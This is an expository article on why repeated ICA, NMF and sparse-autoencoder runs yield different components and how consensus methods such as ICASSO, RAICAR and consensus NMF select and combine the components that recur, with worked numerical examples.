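# Consensus components from repeated ICA and matrix factorization runs, and what they offer sparse autoencoders

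## Why do two runs of the same decomposition give different components?

Matrix decomposition methods describe a large table of measurements with a smaller set of recurring parts. Neuroscientists use them to separate overlapping signals in brain recordings, and geneticists use them to find groups of genes that are active together. More recently, AI researchers have used a related method to break the internal activity of language models into pieces that a person can interpret. Researchers in all these fields want to name the individual parts, such as an eye blink, a cell-division program, or a legal citation.

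Most decomposition methods start from random numbers, and a second fit to the same data often returns different components. Since the early 2000s, researchers in signal processing and genomics have handled this by fitting many times and keeping the components that recur. Whether this also works for language models depends on why the fits differ.

### Coefficients times components

Gillis (2017), in *Introduction to Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, sets out the form that these methods share. Each data point x is a vector, and the method approximates it by a weighted sum of r vectors that serve for the whole data set:

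x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cᵣdᵣ

If the data points are the columns of a matrix X, this becomes X ≈ DC, where D holds the vectors and C holds the coefficients. Each of the r parts is a component, and one complete fit is a run. The methods differ in what else they require of D and C.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent sources in mixed signals. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices, so x = As, where x holds the recordings, s the voices and A the weights. ICA has to recover both s and A from x alone. Independence means that the value of one source gives no information about the value of the other, or formally, that their joint probability density equals the product of their separate densities.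 ICA users generally reserve the word "component" for the source signal, since that is what they want to recover.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in D or C, so components can add up but never cancel. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) factored 13,232 photographs of faces into 49 components, which looked like parts of faces. In gene-expression data, a component is a program, a set of genes with a weight for each, and the coefficients give how much each cell uses it.

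A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes internally for each piece of text. It demands sparsity: only a few components may contribute to any one activation. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, introduced for language models, an encoder and a decoder work as follows:

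z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂. Each learned unit, called a latent, has an entry in z and a row of W_enc that detects it. It also has a column of W_dec, called its decoder direction, that it adds to the reconstruction. The decoder directions together form the dictionary. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be perpendicular. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

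### Order, sign and scale

Some differences between runs are only arbitrary differences in scale, sign or order. In ICA, doubling a source and halving its column of the mixing matrix A leaves their product unchanged. So does flipping the sign of both, or reordering the sources along with their columns. Hyvärinen and Oja fix the scale by giving every source a variance of one, but order and sign remain arbitrary. In NMF, order and scale are arbitrary too, but sign is not, because flipping a component would give it negative entries.

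Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling the rows of an SAE's encoder and the columns of its decoder in the same way gives the same function, with the same latents in a different order. Training usually fixes the scale of each latent by holding every decoder direction at length one. The sign is not ambiguous as long as latent activations cannot be negative.

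Any comparison of runs has to ignore these differences. The usual measure for comparing directions is cosine similarity, d·e / (‖d‖‖e‖), which is the cosine of the angle between vectors d and e. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, regardless of their lengths. Taking the absolute value makes it ignore sign as well. Matching each component to the most similar one in the other run makes the comparison independent of order.

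Much disagreement remains after this clean-up. Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with identical data, differing only in random seed, shared just 30% of their latents.

### Where the real differences come from

A theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) separates the possible causes. It compares an SAE trained on a full sample of activations with one trained, using the same objective, on a random fraction of that sample. As the sample grows, the two sets of latents converge, apart from their order, if three conditions hold: the training loss on the sample approaches the loss over all possible activations, the optimiser gets close to the best solution for its sample, and all the best solutions over all possible activations contain the same latents. These conditions are sufficient in the limit of unlimited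 data, but the theorem doesn't identify which one fails in a given experiment. Each condition has a counterpart in ICA and NMF, where the problem appeared earlier.

An NMF program typically alternates between improving D with C fixed and improving C with D fixed. It stops at a local minimum, where no small change lowers the error, and which minimum it reaches depends on its starting values. NMF is NP-hard, as Gillis notes, so a search guaranteed to find the best solution is impractical for large data.

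In *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, Kotliar, Veres and colleagues simulated cells with known gene programs and ran ICA, NMF and a third method 200 times each on the same data. All three methods gave solutions that varied between runs. Runs frequently split one true program into several components or merged several programs into one.

A local optimum can be a correct solution. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that when data follow the ICA model exactly, the search for a single source among n has 2n local maxima, one for each source and one for its negative. In that case, a new starting point changes only the order and signs of the components. Real data never follow the model exactly, and extra optima appear. Paulo and Belrose also attribute the disagreement between SAEs to local optima. That is plausible, but an experiment that varies only the seed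 cannot distinguish optima that are worse than the best one from optima that are equally good.

Two runs on different samples of the same population would return somewhat different components even if the optimiser always found the global minimum. The amount of data matters a good deal for SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on the model Gemma-2-2B with various amounts of text and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million.

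Two runs can give different components because the data may not determine a single answer. If X = DC exactly, then X = (DQ)(Q⁻¹C) for any invertible matrix Q, so the components DQ fit the data as well as D does. Each method adds requirements to rule out as many such Q as possible, but sometimes they do not rule out enough.

Two Gaussian sources in ICA show this most simply. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each with a bell-curve distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Pick any angle θ and form

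y₁ = cos θ · s₁ + sin θ · s₂

y₂ = −sin θ · s₁ + cos θ · s₂

The variance of y₁ is cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, and y₂ has the same variance. Their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0. Since y₁ and y₂ are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent. The rotated pair therefore satisfies the requirements of ICA as well as the original pair does, at every angle. On a scatter plot, the data form a round cloud with no edges or corners to mark a direction. If a run settles on θ = 45°, each component it returns has an absolute cosine similarity of 0.71 to each true component, and more data would not reveal the error.

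If the sources have uniform distributions instead of bell curves, the cloud becomes a square. After a 45° turn, y₁ reaches its largest value only at a corner, where y₂ has to be 0. Knowing y₁ now gives information about y₂, so they are not independent, and ICA can reject the angle. This is why the standard theory allows at most one Gaussian source. Adali, Kantar and colleagues (2022) add in *Reproducibility in Matrix and Tensor Decompositions* that an algorithm that also uses the order of the samples in time can separate several Gaussian sources, provided that their frequency spectra differ. So whether the data determine an answer depends partly on which of their properties the method uses.

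Two NMF runs can also give different components, because a matrix can have several factorizations with zero error. Gillis gives a 6-by-6 matrix for which finding three components that fit exactly is equivalent to drawing a triangle around one hexagon and inside a larger one. The data span the inner hexagon, and the non-negativity constraint sets the outer one. Four triangles fit when the inner hexagon is half the size of the outer one, and infinitely many fit when it is smaller than that.

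Something similar seems to happen in SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that don't reappear in other runs still lie in much the same lower-dimensional regions of activation space each time. They interpret this as runs often producing different axes for a shared region, as the ICA runs do with the round cloud.

Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *ICASSO*, distinguish algorithmic from statistical reliability. Algorithmic reliability, which Hyvärinen (2013) calls "computational" in *Independent component analysis*, concerns the starting point. They test it by rerunning ICA on the same data from new random values. Statistical reliability concerns the sample, and they test it by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new data set from the old one with replacement and fitting again. If the data don't determine a unique solution,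 the components can vary in either test. Runs with different components but equal error suggest this, although two separate local minima with nearly equal error would look much the same.

### The exception: principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) also has the form X ≈ DC, but repeated runs give the same components. PCA makes its components perpendicular and ranks them by the share of variance each captures. Gillis notes that every local minimum of its least-squares problem is global, so the starting point doesn't matter.

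The remaining ambiguities are minor. Each component can point either way, and the gene-analysis method in *ROMA* chooses the direction using prior knowledge about the signs of particular genes. If two components capture exactly the same variance, as in the round cloud, any rotation within the plane they span is equally good (*Seven confluence principles*).

PCA's components are unique only for a fixed data set, and a fresh sample would shift them somewhat. Their uniqueness also depends on the convention that components are perpendicular, which the processes behind the data need not be. In simulations by Kotliar and colleagues, the principal components were blends of the true gene programs, whereas ICA and NMF could recover the programs themselves. This is the reason to use ICA and NMF even though their results vary between runs.

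### Rerunning, and why the best run is not enough

The consensus approach uses the variation between runs to decide which components to keep. It repeats the decomposition many times with new seeds, resampled data or both, and groups similar components across runs. It then drops components that rarely recur and replaces each remaining group with a single consensus component, such as the average or the most typical member. Himberg and Hyvärinen built ICASSO to do this for ICA, and Kotliar and colleagues did it for gene programs with consensus NMF. The approach assumes that strong structure in the data will lead most runs to the same component, while accidents of one starting point will not recur. This assumption fails on the round cloud, where each run can land on a different angle, so no tight group forms even though every run has found the same plane.

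A simpler approach is to run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the lowest error. Adali and colleagues describe this as the common approach when the error is a plain distance between data and reconstruction. It protects against a run that got badly stuck, but the error is one number for the whole set of components. If fifteen of twenty components would return in every run and the other five are arbitrary, the lowest-error run still contains all twenty, and its error doesn't show which five are arbitrary. Himberg and Hyvärinen argued at the outset that even a perfect measure of overall quality gives no information about the reliability of each component.

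A run's error can also be a poor guide to whether its components as a set are correct. In *Identifying Stable Components of Matrix/Tensor Factorizations*, Van Eyndhoven, Vervliet and colleagues (2019) note that components may differ substantially between local optima with nearly equal errors. In noisy recordings, the wrong solution may even have the lowest error, because a run can lower its error by using a component to fit a strong artifact and leaving out a real source.

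SAEs can reconstruct well without learning the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues trained Gemma SAEs on 5 million tokens, and the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as those of the 500-million-token reference, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading latents densely over the whole space, but it would reveal no structure.

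Repeated runs can all give the same poor answer, so error is still useful alongside recurrence. Adali and colleagues compared two ICA algorithms on artificial sources, one that assumed a fixed shape for the source distributions and one that adapted the shape to the data. The adaptive algorithm varied more from run to run, but it separated sources of every shape they tried, including those the fixed one failed to separate.

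## How does ICASSO decide which components are reliable?

Himberg and Hyvärinen published ICASSO, a MATLAB package, in 2003. It treats each component from each run as a point, with similar components close together. If almost every run finds a component, its estimates form a tight cluster, while unreliable estimates scatter. Himberg and Hyvärinen expected the procedure to work for other methods too, if there is a way to measure how similar two estimates are.

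### Comparing every estimate with every other

ICASSO repeatedly runs FastICA, an algorithm that looks for sources whose distributions are as far from a bell curve as possible. The user chooses one group of settings for all M runs, including the contrast function, which is the formula that measures this distance. Each run then uses different starting values, a different bootstrap sample of the data, or both.

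Each run returns a demixing matrix W, which recovers the sources s from the recorded channels x as s = Wx. Each row of W holds the weights for one source. ICASSO stacks the rows from all runs and treats each row as one estimate of a component, so 15 runs with 20 components each give 300 estimates.

The similarity of two estimates is the absolute value of the correlation between their source signals. ICASSO can find it without computing the signals. If wᵢ and wⱼ are two rows and Σ is the covariance matrix of the recording, the two signals have covariance wᵢΣwⱼᵀ. Since both have a variance of one, this covariance is also their correlation. With the stacked rows as W, the full table of correlations and the similarities are

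R = WΣWᵀ

σᵢⱼ = |rᵢⱼ|

If preprocessing has made the channels uncorrelated with a variance of one, Σ is the identity matrix, and σᵢⱼ is the absolute cosine similarity of the two rows. Wei, Bao and Fan (2022) note in *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* that bootstrapping requires an extra normalisation. This is needed because a source with a variance of one in the resampled data will usually have a slightly different variance in the original data.

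### Building the clusters and scoring them

ICASSO converts similarity to distance, d = 1 − σ. Each estimate starts as its own cluster, and ICASSO merges the two closest clusters at each step. The merges form a tree, which the user can cut at any number of clusters. Aalto University's *Icasso documentation* gives the dimension of the data as the default number, and 1,000 to 2,000 estimates as the most this kind of clustering can comfortably handle.

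ICASSO measures the distance between two clusters by average linkage, the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each cluster. Himberg and Hyvärinen rejected single linkage, which uses only the closest pair, because it is reputed to be sensitive to noise. They also tried complete linkage, which uses the most distant pair, but it joined clusters inconsistently when they asked for fewer clusters than the data had dimensions.

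Each cluster C then gets a quality index, Iq. It is the mean similarity inside the cluster minus the mean similarity between its members and all estimates outside it:

Iq(C) = (1/|C|²) Σ σᵢⱼ [i and j in C] − (1/(|C|·|C′|)) Σ σᵢⱼ [i in C, j in C′]

Here |C| is the number of estimates in the cluster, and C′ is the set of estimates outside it. A component that is identical in every run and uncorrelated with all other estimates scores 1.

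For example, a cluster might contain three estimates that have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to every estimate outside. The first sum covers nine pairs because it includes each estimate paired with itself. The three self-pairs contribute 1 each and the other six pairs contribute 0.9 each, for a total of 8.4 and an average of 0.93. Subtracting 0.1 gives an Iq of 0.83. A looser cluster of three, with similarities of 0.5 inside and 0.2 outside, has an Iq of (3 + 6 × 0.5)/9 − 0.2 = 0.47.

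The self-pairs raise the scores of small clusters. With 15 estimates instead of three, the same similarities give 0.81 and 0.33, so Iq values for loose clusters are hard to compare between analyses with different numbers of runs. The formula would give a cluster with a single member a nearly perfect score, since that member's only similarity inside the cluster is to itself. Wei and colleagues used software that returned no Iq for such clusters, and they treated the missing value as a sign of very poor reliability.

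A more practical weakness is that Iq measures how tight a cluster is, but not how many runs contributed to it. If five of fifteen runs find exactly the same component, and its mean similarity to components outside the cluster is 0.05, the cluster scores 0.95 even though the other ten runs missed it.

For this reason, Wei and colleagues also counted the members of each cluster. If every run finds every component, each cluster should have as many members as there were runs. They tested four ICA algorithms on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In one data set with 12 components, 60 runs of FastICA gave a median Iq of 0.95, yet at least two of the 12 clusters had the wrong number of members. Infomax had a median Iq of 0.98 on the same data, and all its clusters had the right number. The differences in Iq among the four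 algorithms were not statistically significant on this data set, so the counts were the more informative check here.

### One estimate for each cluster

A tight cluster contains many slightly different estimates, and ICASSO returns only one of them, the centrotype. *Icasso algorithm*, stabilized-ica's documentation of a current Python version of the method, defines the centrotype as the member with the largest sum of similarities to the other members. Suppose a cluster has three estimates, where A and B have a similarity of 0.95, B and C of 0.90, and A and C of 0.80. The sums are 1.75 for A, 1.85 for B and 1.70 for C, so B is the centrotype.

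Users can also average the cluster, but they would first have to give all its members the same sign, because estimates of the same source with opposite signs would cancel out. A centrotype doesn't need this step, and it is a solution the algorithm actually reached. Himberg and Hyvärinen consider either one more reliable than an estimate from a single run if it comes from a compact cluster.

FastICA keeps the sources within one run uncorrelated with each other. ICASSO chooses centrotypes one by one, and they can come from many different runs, so as a set they are usually only approximately uncorrelated. According to the Aalto documentation, users whose analysis needs exactly uncorrelated sources have to restore this property themselves.

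### A test on two minutes of brain activity

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried ICASSO on a magnetoencephalography (MEG) recording. MEG uses sensors around the head to measure the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The recording was a useful test because it contained disturbances with known causes: eye movements, the heartbeat, biting and a digital watch. The experimenters produced some of these on purpose, for example by having the subject bite for up to 20 seconds.

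The recording lasted about two minutes and had 122 channels and 17,730 samples. Himberg and Hyvärinen used principal component analysis to reduce the 122 channels to 20 dimensions, which removes noise and makes overfitting less likely. They then ran FastICA 15 times from new starting values and grouped the resulting 300 estimates into 20 clusters.

When the clusters were ranked by Iq, the values dropped noticeably between the tenth and the twelfth. The components that could be identified all ranked near the top: eye movements were first and second, the heartbeat third, biting fifth and sixth, and the watch seventh.

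The fourth component had no known explanation. It ranked in the top four in every repetition, including those with a different contrast function or with bootstrapping. Himberg and Hyvärinen called it "extremely interesting" and left open whether it had a physiological cause. They could not explain the eighth to eleventh components either. A high Iq gave them a reason to look for a cause, but that cause need not lie in the brain, as the heartbeat and watch components show.

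The biting components were less stable than the others in some repetitions, especially when Himberg and Hyvärinen replaced kurtosis, a contrast function that uses the fourth power of the signal, with one that uses the hyperbolic tangent. Biting was a real source in this recording, so a component with a low Iq isn't necessarily spurious. The contrast function may be poorly suited to that source.

### New starting points or new data

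Khiara (2022), in *Comparing the Reliability of Independent Component Analysis Algorithms for Neuroimaging Time Series*, repeated the MEG experiment. When only the starting values varied, about ten clusters had an Iq near 1, and the scores ranged from 0.999 to 0.669. When Khiara also bootstrapped the data, only two clusters had an Iq near 1, and the scores ranged from 0.986 to 0.544.

The lower scores with bootstrapping suggest that a different sample would have given a noticeably different result for most of these components. Both analyses used the same algorithm and contrast function, but only the second varied the data, so the first could not have shown this. Khiara concluded instead that FastICA was more reliable without bootstrapping, and that the settings with bootstrapping may not suit MEG data, which seems to be the wrong interpretation.

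Suppose a recording contains one enormous spike that lasts a single time point. A source consisting almost entirely of that spike has a distribution very far from a bell curve, so FastICA may find it from every starting point, which would give it an Iq near 1. With bootstrapping, though, about 37% of the runs would have no spike to find, because a bootstrap sample of a recording with N time points leaves out any particular one with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ.

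Rerunning some algorithms from new starting values also cannot show whether their components are reliable. Wei and colleagues list five ICA algorithms that return the same result every time. Any of them would pass this test perfectly, even though its components still depend on the sample.

Bootstrapping from a fixed starting value only partly isolates the effect of the sample. Changing the data also changes the objective function, so the same starting value can lead to a different local optimum. If a component is stable under new starting values but unstable under bootstrapping, the sample is the likely cause of the instability. If it is unstable under both, the two causes are hard to separate.

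The result of bootstrapping also depends on what the researcher resamples. Himberg and Hyvärinen resampled one recording, so they tested whether components would recur in other data from the same session. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* applied ICASSO to fMRI data from 1,084 people and resampled the people, drawing 1,084 with replacement for each bootstrap sample. A component that recurs across these samples does not depend on a few unusual individuals, which is a stronger result than recurrence within one person's recording.

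Any two bootstrap samples still share about 40% of the original data points, because each contains about 63% of them. *Identifying reliable independent components via split-half comparisons* (2009) uses two halves of the data, which have no points in common, but each fit then has only half as much data to work with. A later test by Hyvärinen, one of ICASSO's inventors, checks whether a component with the same mixing weights appears in different subjects or in different parts of a large data set, as he describes it in *Publications*. The test gives each component a p-value, a statistical scale that Iq lacks.

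In *RELICA*, Artoni and Micera (2014) applied bootstrapping to EEG recordings from 14 people during a memory task. Many of the stable components seemed to come from the brain, but others came from the eyes or from power-line hum. Resampling removes components that arise by chance in a particular sample, but it doesn't remove power-line hum because the hum is present throughout the data.

### Brain images and the choice of a cut-off

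In 2004 Himberg and Hyvärinen, with Esposito, extended their tests to fMRI, where a component is usually a brain map with a time course showing when the mapped regions were active. Much as in the MEG experiment, the components they expected came out as reliable, and so did some with no obvious interpretation. They recommended looking for the technical or physical cause of the uninterpreted ones.

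ICASSO later became common in brain imaging, and many researchers now use a fixed cut-off instead of examining the clusters by eye, as Himberg and Hyvärinen did. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*, which used 20 runs, cites earlier work that counted components as reliable above an Iq of 0.8. According to *Symmetric data-driven fusion of diffusion tensor MRI*, most studies choose a cut-off between 0.8 and 0.9. That paper's own analysis used 500 runs and kept only components above 0.9.

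These cut-offs are conventions, and 0.8 is less strict than it looks. In the round cloud example, two Gaussian sources leave the data with no preferred axes. Suppose that 18 of 20 components recur perfectly in 15 runs, and that each run returns a random pair of perpendicular axes in the plane of the remaining two. ICASSO has to divide these 30 axes between two clusters. If it divides them evenly, each cluster covers a quarter turn. The mean absolute cosine between two random directions within a quarter turn is 8/π², or 0.81. Including each axis's similarity to itself raises this to 0.82. Subtracting the mean similarity to everything outside the cluster, about 0.02, gives both clusters a score of about 0.80, even though their axes are arbitrary.

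Khiara's results also suggest that the usable part of the scale is narrow, since even the worst of the 20 clusters scored 0.67 with new starting values. Himberg and Hyvärinen meant Iq to accompany a plot, in which ICASSO draws all the estimates in two dimensions, outlines each cluster, and connects similar estimates with lines. A perfectly reliable component appears as a single dot. The arbitrary axes from the round cloud would appear as two wide clusters with many lines between them, which is easier to notice in the plot than in a score of 0.80.

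The ranking of settings can also change with the kind of data. In Khiara's MEG analysis, the hyperbolic tangent gave slightly more clusters with an Iq near 1 than the fourth-power setting did, but on fMRI data from three people it gave less reliable components. Reliability on one data set is therefore weak evidence of how an algorithm will behave on another.

### RAICAR: one estimate from every run

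Yang, LaConte and colleagues, in *Ranking and Averaging Independent Component Analysis by Reproducibility (RAICAR)*, also rerun FastICA from new starting values. They form each group from exactly one estimate per run, whereas ICASSO allows clusters of any size.

RAICAR begins with the strongest correlation between any two estimates from different runs. Say this links component 4 of run 1 with component 9 of run 2. RAICAR then searches run 3 for the best match to each of them. Usually both have the same best match, which joins the group. If their best matches differ, RAICAR takes the one with the higher correlation. It does the same for the other runs, then repeats the whole search until it has as many groups as there are components in a run.

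RAICAR scores a group by adding up the correlations between all pairs of its members, leaving out those below a threshold. It sets the threshold at a dip in the histogram of all the correlations. With K runs, a group has K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is also its maximum score because no correlation exceeds 1. Yang and colleagues keep the groups that score at least half the maximum, which for 15 runs is 52.5 out of 105.

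RAICAR's score does depend on how many runs found the component. In the earlier example, where five of fifteen runs find a component in identical form, the five matching estimates make ten pairs with a correlation of 1. If all the other pairs fall below the threshold, the component scores 10 out of a possible 105 and RAICAR drops it, whereas its Iq in ICASSO was 0.95. But RAICAR's score does not measure similarity to estimates outside the group, so it cannot show that two groups are close to each other.

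A drawback of taking one estimate from every run is that a run that missed the component still contributes its closest substitute. The threshold limits the effect of these substitutes on the score. Yang and colleagues found that changing the threshold made little difference in their data. *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection* later used no threshold and averaged all the correlations in a group.

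RAICAR averages the grouped estimates to produce its final component, whereas ICASSO returns a centrotype. Yang and colleagues tested whether this average is better than a single run, using simulated brain images with six known sources, a varying background and noise. Single runs recovered the faintest source with very uneven accuracy. Ten repetitions of RAICAR gave nearly the same result for that source each time, and it was more accurate than most of the single runs. Because the true sources were known, this is evidence of better accuracy as well as better agreement, but only for data built to contain a few separate sources.

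## How does consensus NMF turn many runs into one set of components?

Geneticists who used NMF had the same problem as ICASSO users, and two of their solutions came before consensus NMF. One compares how different runs group the samples, so it doesn't need to match components. The other clusters the components, similar to ICASSO, and Kotliar and colleagues adapted it into consensus NMF for single-cell data.

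### Averaging the groupings of samples

Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, wanted to find subtypes of cancer from gene activity in tumour samples. They ran NMF and grouped the samples by the component each one used most. From each run they built a connectivity matrix, a table with one row and one column per sample. Its entry cᵢⱼ is 1 if samples i and j are in the same group and 0 if they are not. The consensus matrix is the average of these tables over R runs:

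c̄ᵢⱼ = (1/R) Σᵣ cᵢⱼ⁽ʳ⁾

An entry of 0.7 in the consensus matrix means two samples shared a group in 70% of the runs. If the seed makes no difference, every entry is 0 or 1. Brunet and colleagues added runs until the matrix stopped changing, usually after 20 to 100 runs.

The table records only which samples are grouped together, so the order of the components doesn't matter. The scale of the components does matter, because doubling one component's coefficients can move samples into its group.

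On 38 bone marrow samples from patients with two types of leukemia, 50 runs of NMF with two components always gave the same split. A different clustering method, the self-organizing map, produced one split in about 70% of its runs and another in about 30%. NMF always grouped two samples diagnosed as one type of leukemia with samples of the other type. Brunet and colleagues mention misdiagnosis as a possible reason. The consensus matrix cannot show whether the diagnosis or the grouping was wrong, because a consistent error and a correct regrouping both give entries of 1.

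Consensus matrices also allow comparisons between systems that have no components in common. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, ran a Bayesian form of NMF 50 times on people's brain responses to photographs, with 20 components per run. They did the same with the activations of artificial vision networks. For each system, a consensus matrix recorded how often each pair of photographs had the same strongest component. The networks' matrices resembled those of the brain's ventral pathway, which handles object recognition, more than those of two other visual pathways. Two standard measures had shown the networks to be highly similar to all three pathways.

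One drawback is that each sample has to go into a single group. A dividing muscle cell uses both a muscle program and a cell-division program, but the table records only the stronger one. The table also doesn't give the researcher a final set of components.

### Clustering components from resampled genomes

Alexandrov, Nik-Zainal and colleagues needed the components themselves in *Deciphering Signatures of Mutational Processes Operative in Human Cancer* (2013). Tobacco smoke, ultraviolet light and faulty DNA repair each leave a typical mixture of mutations in a cancer genome, called a mutational signature. The team counted 96 types of mutation in each genome and used NMF to separate the signatures. The coefficients give the number of mutations that each process contributed to each genome.

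Each run starts by bootstrapping every genome, redrawing the same total number of mutations and choosing each type with a probability equal to its share in the original genome. The procedure then fits NMF from random starting values. After usually 400 to 500 runs, it pools the signatures, clusters them by cosine similarity with a variant of k-means, and averages each cluster. The spread within a cluster gives error bars for each mutation type. A signature forms a tight cluster only if it recurs despite changes in both the seed and the data.

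In a simulation with 100 genomes and ten known signatures, the averages had a mean cosine similarity above 0.98 to the true signatures. Other simulations showed that signatures responsible for less than 5% of the mutations can be hard to distinguish.

The procedure can also lose a signature that closely resembles another. In 21 breast cancer genomes, Alexandrov and colleagues found four signatures, although their earlier analysis had found five. The missing one was similar to one of the other four and had mostly merged into it. They concluded that, with resampling and their new criteria for the number of signatures, 21 genomes were too few to identify the fifth accurately.

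### From repeated runs to a pool of programs

Kotliar and colleagues analyzed counts of RNA molecules for each gene in thousands of single cells. They distinguished identity programs, which belong to one cell type, from activity programs, such as cell division, which can occur in several types. An activity program is harder to find because it always appears alongside an identity program.

Before fitting, consensus NMF selects the 2,000 genes whose activity varies most beyond the expected noise. It scales each gene to a variance of one, so that a few very active genes don't dominate, but it doesn't subtract the mean, because that would create negative numbers. It then runs NMF R times with K components. In each run, gₖ holds the gene weights of program k, and uₖ is a cell's usage of that program.

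The runs differ only in their random seeds. Alexandrov and colleagues could resample individual mutations because their data were counts, but Kotliar and colleagues fit normalised data and did not resample. In Himberg and Hyvärinen's terms, consensus NMF therefore tests algorithmic reliability but not statistical reliability, so a program that depends on a few unusual cells could still recur in every run. Kotliar and colleagues partly addressed this by separately checking where each program's usage came from. In their mouse visual cortex data, no more than 15% of any program's usage came from a single mouse.

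The algorithm next divides each program by its length, since NMF leaves the scale arbitrary. For two vectors g and h of length one, the squared Euclidean distance depends only on their cosine similarity:

‖g − h‖² = 2 − 2 cos(g, h)

Identical programs have a distance of 0. Programs with no genes in common have a distance of √2 (about 1.41), which is the maximum for vectors without negative entries. The algorithm then pools the programs from all runs, so 200 runs with 14 components each give 2,800 programs.

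### Removing merged and split programs

Splits and merges are common in single NMF runs, and they tend to occur together when K equals the true number of programs. A run that uses two components for one program has one too few for the rest, so it has to merge two programs or miss one.

Consensus NMF removes such components by checking how close each one is to its nearest neighbours in the pool. The number of neighbours is L = ρR, and the mean distance to them is

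D(g) = (1/L) Σ ‖g − h‖ [h among the L nearest neighbours of g]

The algorithm keeps g only if D(g) is below a threshold τ. Kotliar and colleagues set ρ to 0.3, so L is 60 for 200 runs.

Suppose that 160 of 200 runs find program A intact, while 20 runs merge A and B in equal parts. Each intact copy of A has 159 near-identical neighbours, so its D is almost 0. A merged component has only 19, so the other 41 of its 60 nearest neighbours must be different components. If A and B have no genes in common, the closest of these are intact copies of A or B, at a distance of 0.77. The merged component's D is then 41 × 0.77 / 60, or about 0.52, so the algorithm discards it at the threshold of 0.03 that Kotliar and colleagues used in their simulations.

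Without the filter, the later clustering step would assign the merged components to clusters, and they could pull the cluster for A towards B. If there were enough of them, they could also take up one of the K clusters, and two true programs would then have to share another.

Kotliar and colleagues describe ρ as the fraction of runs that must contain a program for it to be kept. This is only approximately right, because D is an average. If a program appears in 50 of 200 runs, each copy has 49 close neighbours, and the other 11 of the 60 neighbours in the average must come from other programs. If those 11 are at a distance of 0.77, D is 0.14, and the program fails every threshold they used. But if they come from a similar program at a distance of 0.1, D is only 0.02, and the program passes. So a program that recurs in a minority of runs is more likely to be kept if it resembles another one.

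The threshold τ depends on the data and on the researcher's judgement. Kotliar and colleagues plotted a histogram of D for each data set and cut off its long tail. Their thresholds ranged from 0.03 in the simulations to 0.10 in two of the real data sets. For a single pair of programs, these distances correspond to cosine similarities of 0.9995 and 0.995, far above the cut-offs common in research on sparse autoencoders. For ρ, they first used 0.35 in the simulations, and changing it to 0.3 did not affect the results.

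Later users have often chosen looser thresholds. *Epigenetic modulation of stromal cell states underpins pathological tissue niches*, a study of Crohn's disease, used 0.2 for its gene-activity data and removed 5% of the components. *Single-cell integration reveals metaplasia in inflammatory gut diseases* used 0.3 in one analysis and removed 6%. The Crohn's study also applied a new implementation of the algorithm to DNA accessibility data, with a threshold of 2.0. The largest possible distance between components of length one is 1.41, so this threshold removes nothing. A study that reports using consensus NMF may therefore not have filtered out the rare components.

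### Medians and a final fit

K-means groups the surviving programs into K clusters. It repeatedly assigns each program to the nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the average of its members. Unlike RAICAR, k-means doesn't need an estimate from every run, so a run that split or merged a program may contribute nothing to that program's cluster once the filter has removed the run's faulty components.

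The consensus program takes the median weight of each gene across the cluster:

gₖⱼ = median of the weights of gene j in cluster k

If five members give a gene the weights 0.30, 0.31, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.05, the median is 0.30, while the mean is 0.25. The median is less sensitive to a faulty component that got through the filter. The median of non-negative weights is also non-negative, so the result still meets the main requirement of NMF. The algorithm then rescales each program so that its weights add up to one.

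Because each gene's median can come from a different run, the consensus program usually isn't identical to any program that NMF returned. It therefore has no usages of its own, unlike ICASSO's centrotype. Combining the usages from the original runs would work poorly, because each run estimated them for its own version of the programs. If a run split a program in two, for example, it also divided the usage between the halves.

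Consensus NMF therefore fits the usages again with the programs held fixed. For each cell, with gene activity x, it solves

minimise ‖x − Σₖ uₖgₖ‖² subject to uₖ ≥ 0

Fitting the usages with the programs fixed is much easier than NMF, which has local minima because programs and usages change together. With the programs fixed, every local minimum is also a global one, so the final fit doesn't bring back the dependence on the seed. The fit also gives a fair measure of the reconstruction error of the consensus programs as a set, which no single run has optimised.

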